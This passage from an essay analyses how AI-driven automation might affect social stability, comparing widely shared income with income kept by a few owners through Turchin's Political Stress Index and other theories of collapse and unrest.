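Turchin's Political Stress Index doesn't measure the most important difference between these two futures, because it tracks wages and not income from other sources. If the same number of people keep working, the relative wage drops to a sixth of its old level in both cases, and the popular term of the index rises sixfold. Yet in the first case people's income is more than three times what their pay used to be. In an economy run by AI, researchers would have to replace wages with total income in the index. On that measure, ordinary people's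 income would rise from 60 per cent of output per person to 70 per cent in the first case and fall to 10 per cent in the second.

| Theory | If everyone shares the income | If a few owners keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Ibn Khaldun | Comfort weakens solidarity, which matters less if machines do the fighting | Owners who no longer need one another become rivals |
| Glubb | Decadence spreads to everyone | Decadence begins among the owners |
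| Tainter | Trouble recedes, unless the country makes promises it can't keep when growth slows | The country has the same resources, but most people get little in return for supporting its institutions |
| Turchin | Hardship falls, but people still compete for high office | Poor workers and displaced professionals make serious unrest likely |
| Intelligence curse | Danger if the government can stop the payments at will | Owners and rulers neglect everyone else |
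| Gradual disempowerment | People live well but may lose the power to protect their income | People lose both income and influence |

When a few owners keep the income, Turchin's theory predicts revolt, while the evidence from oil states suggests that the rulers could stay in power for decades. Which is more likely depends on how much the owners still need other people. If they rely on human police, engineers and officials who also have to live on $15,000, a revolt has a good chance. If machines do those jobs, the owners could survive much anger. They could also calm it by giving everyone else another $15,000 a year, which would double those people's income and cost the owners about 11 per cent of theirs.

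Sharing the income prevents hardship, but how people receive it also matters. Kuwait's citizens live comfortably on oil money, yet their ruler suspended parliament in 2024. A yearly payment that a government can cancel protects people less than shares they own, and even shares are only as secure as the courts that enforce ownership rights. People would be safest if they secured those rights while the country still needed their work.
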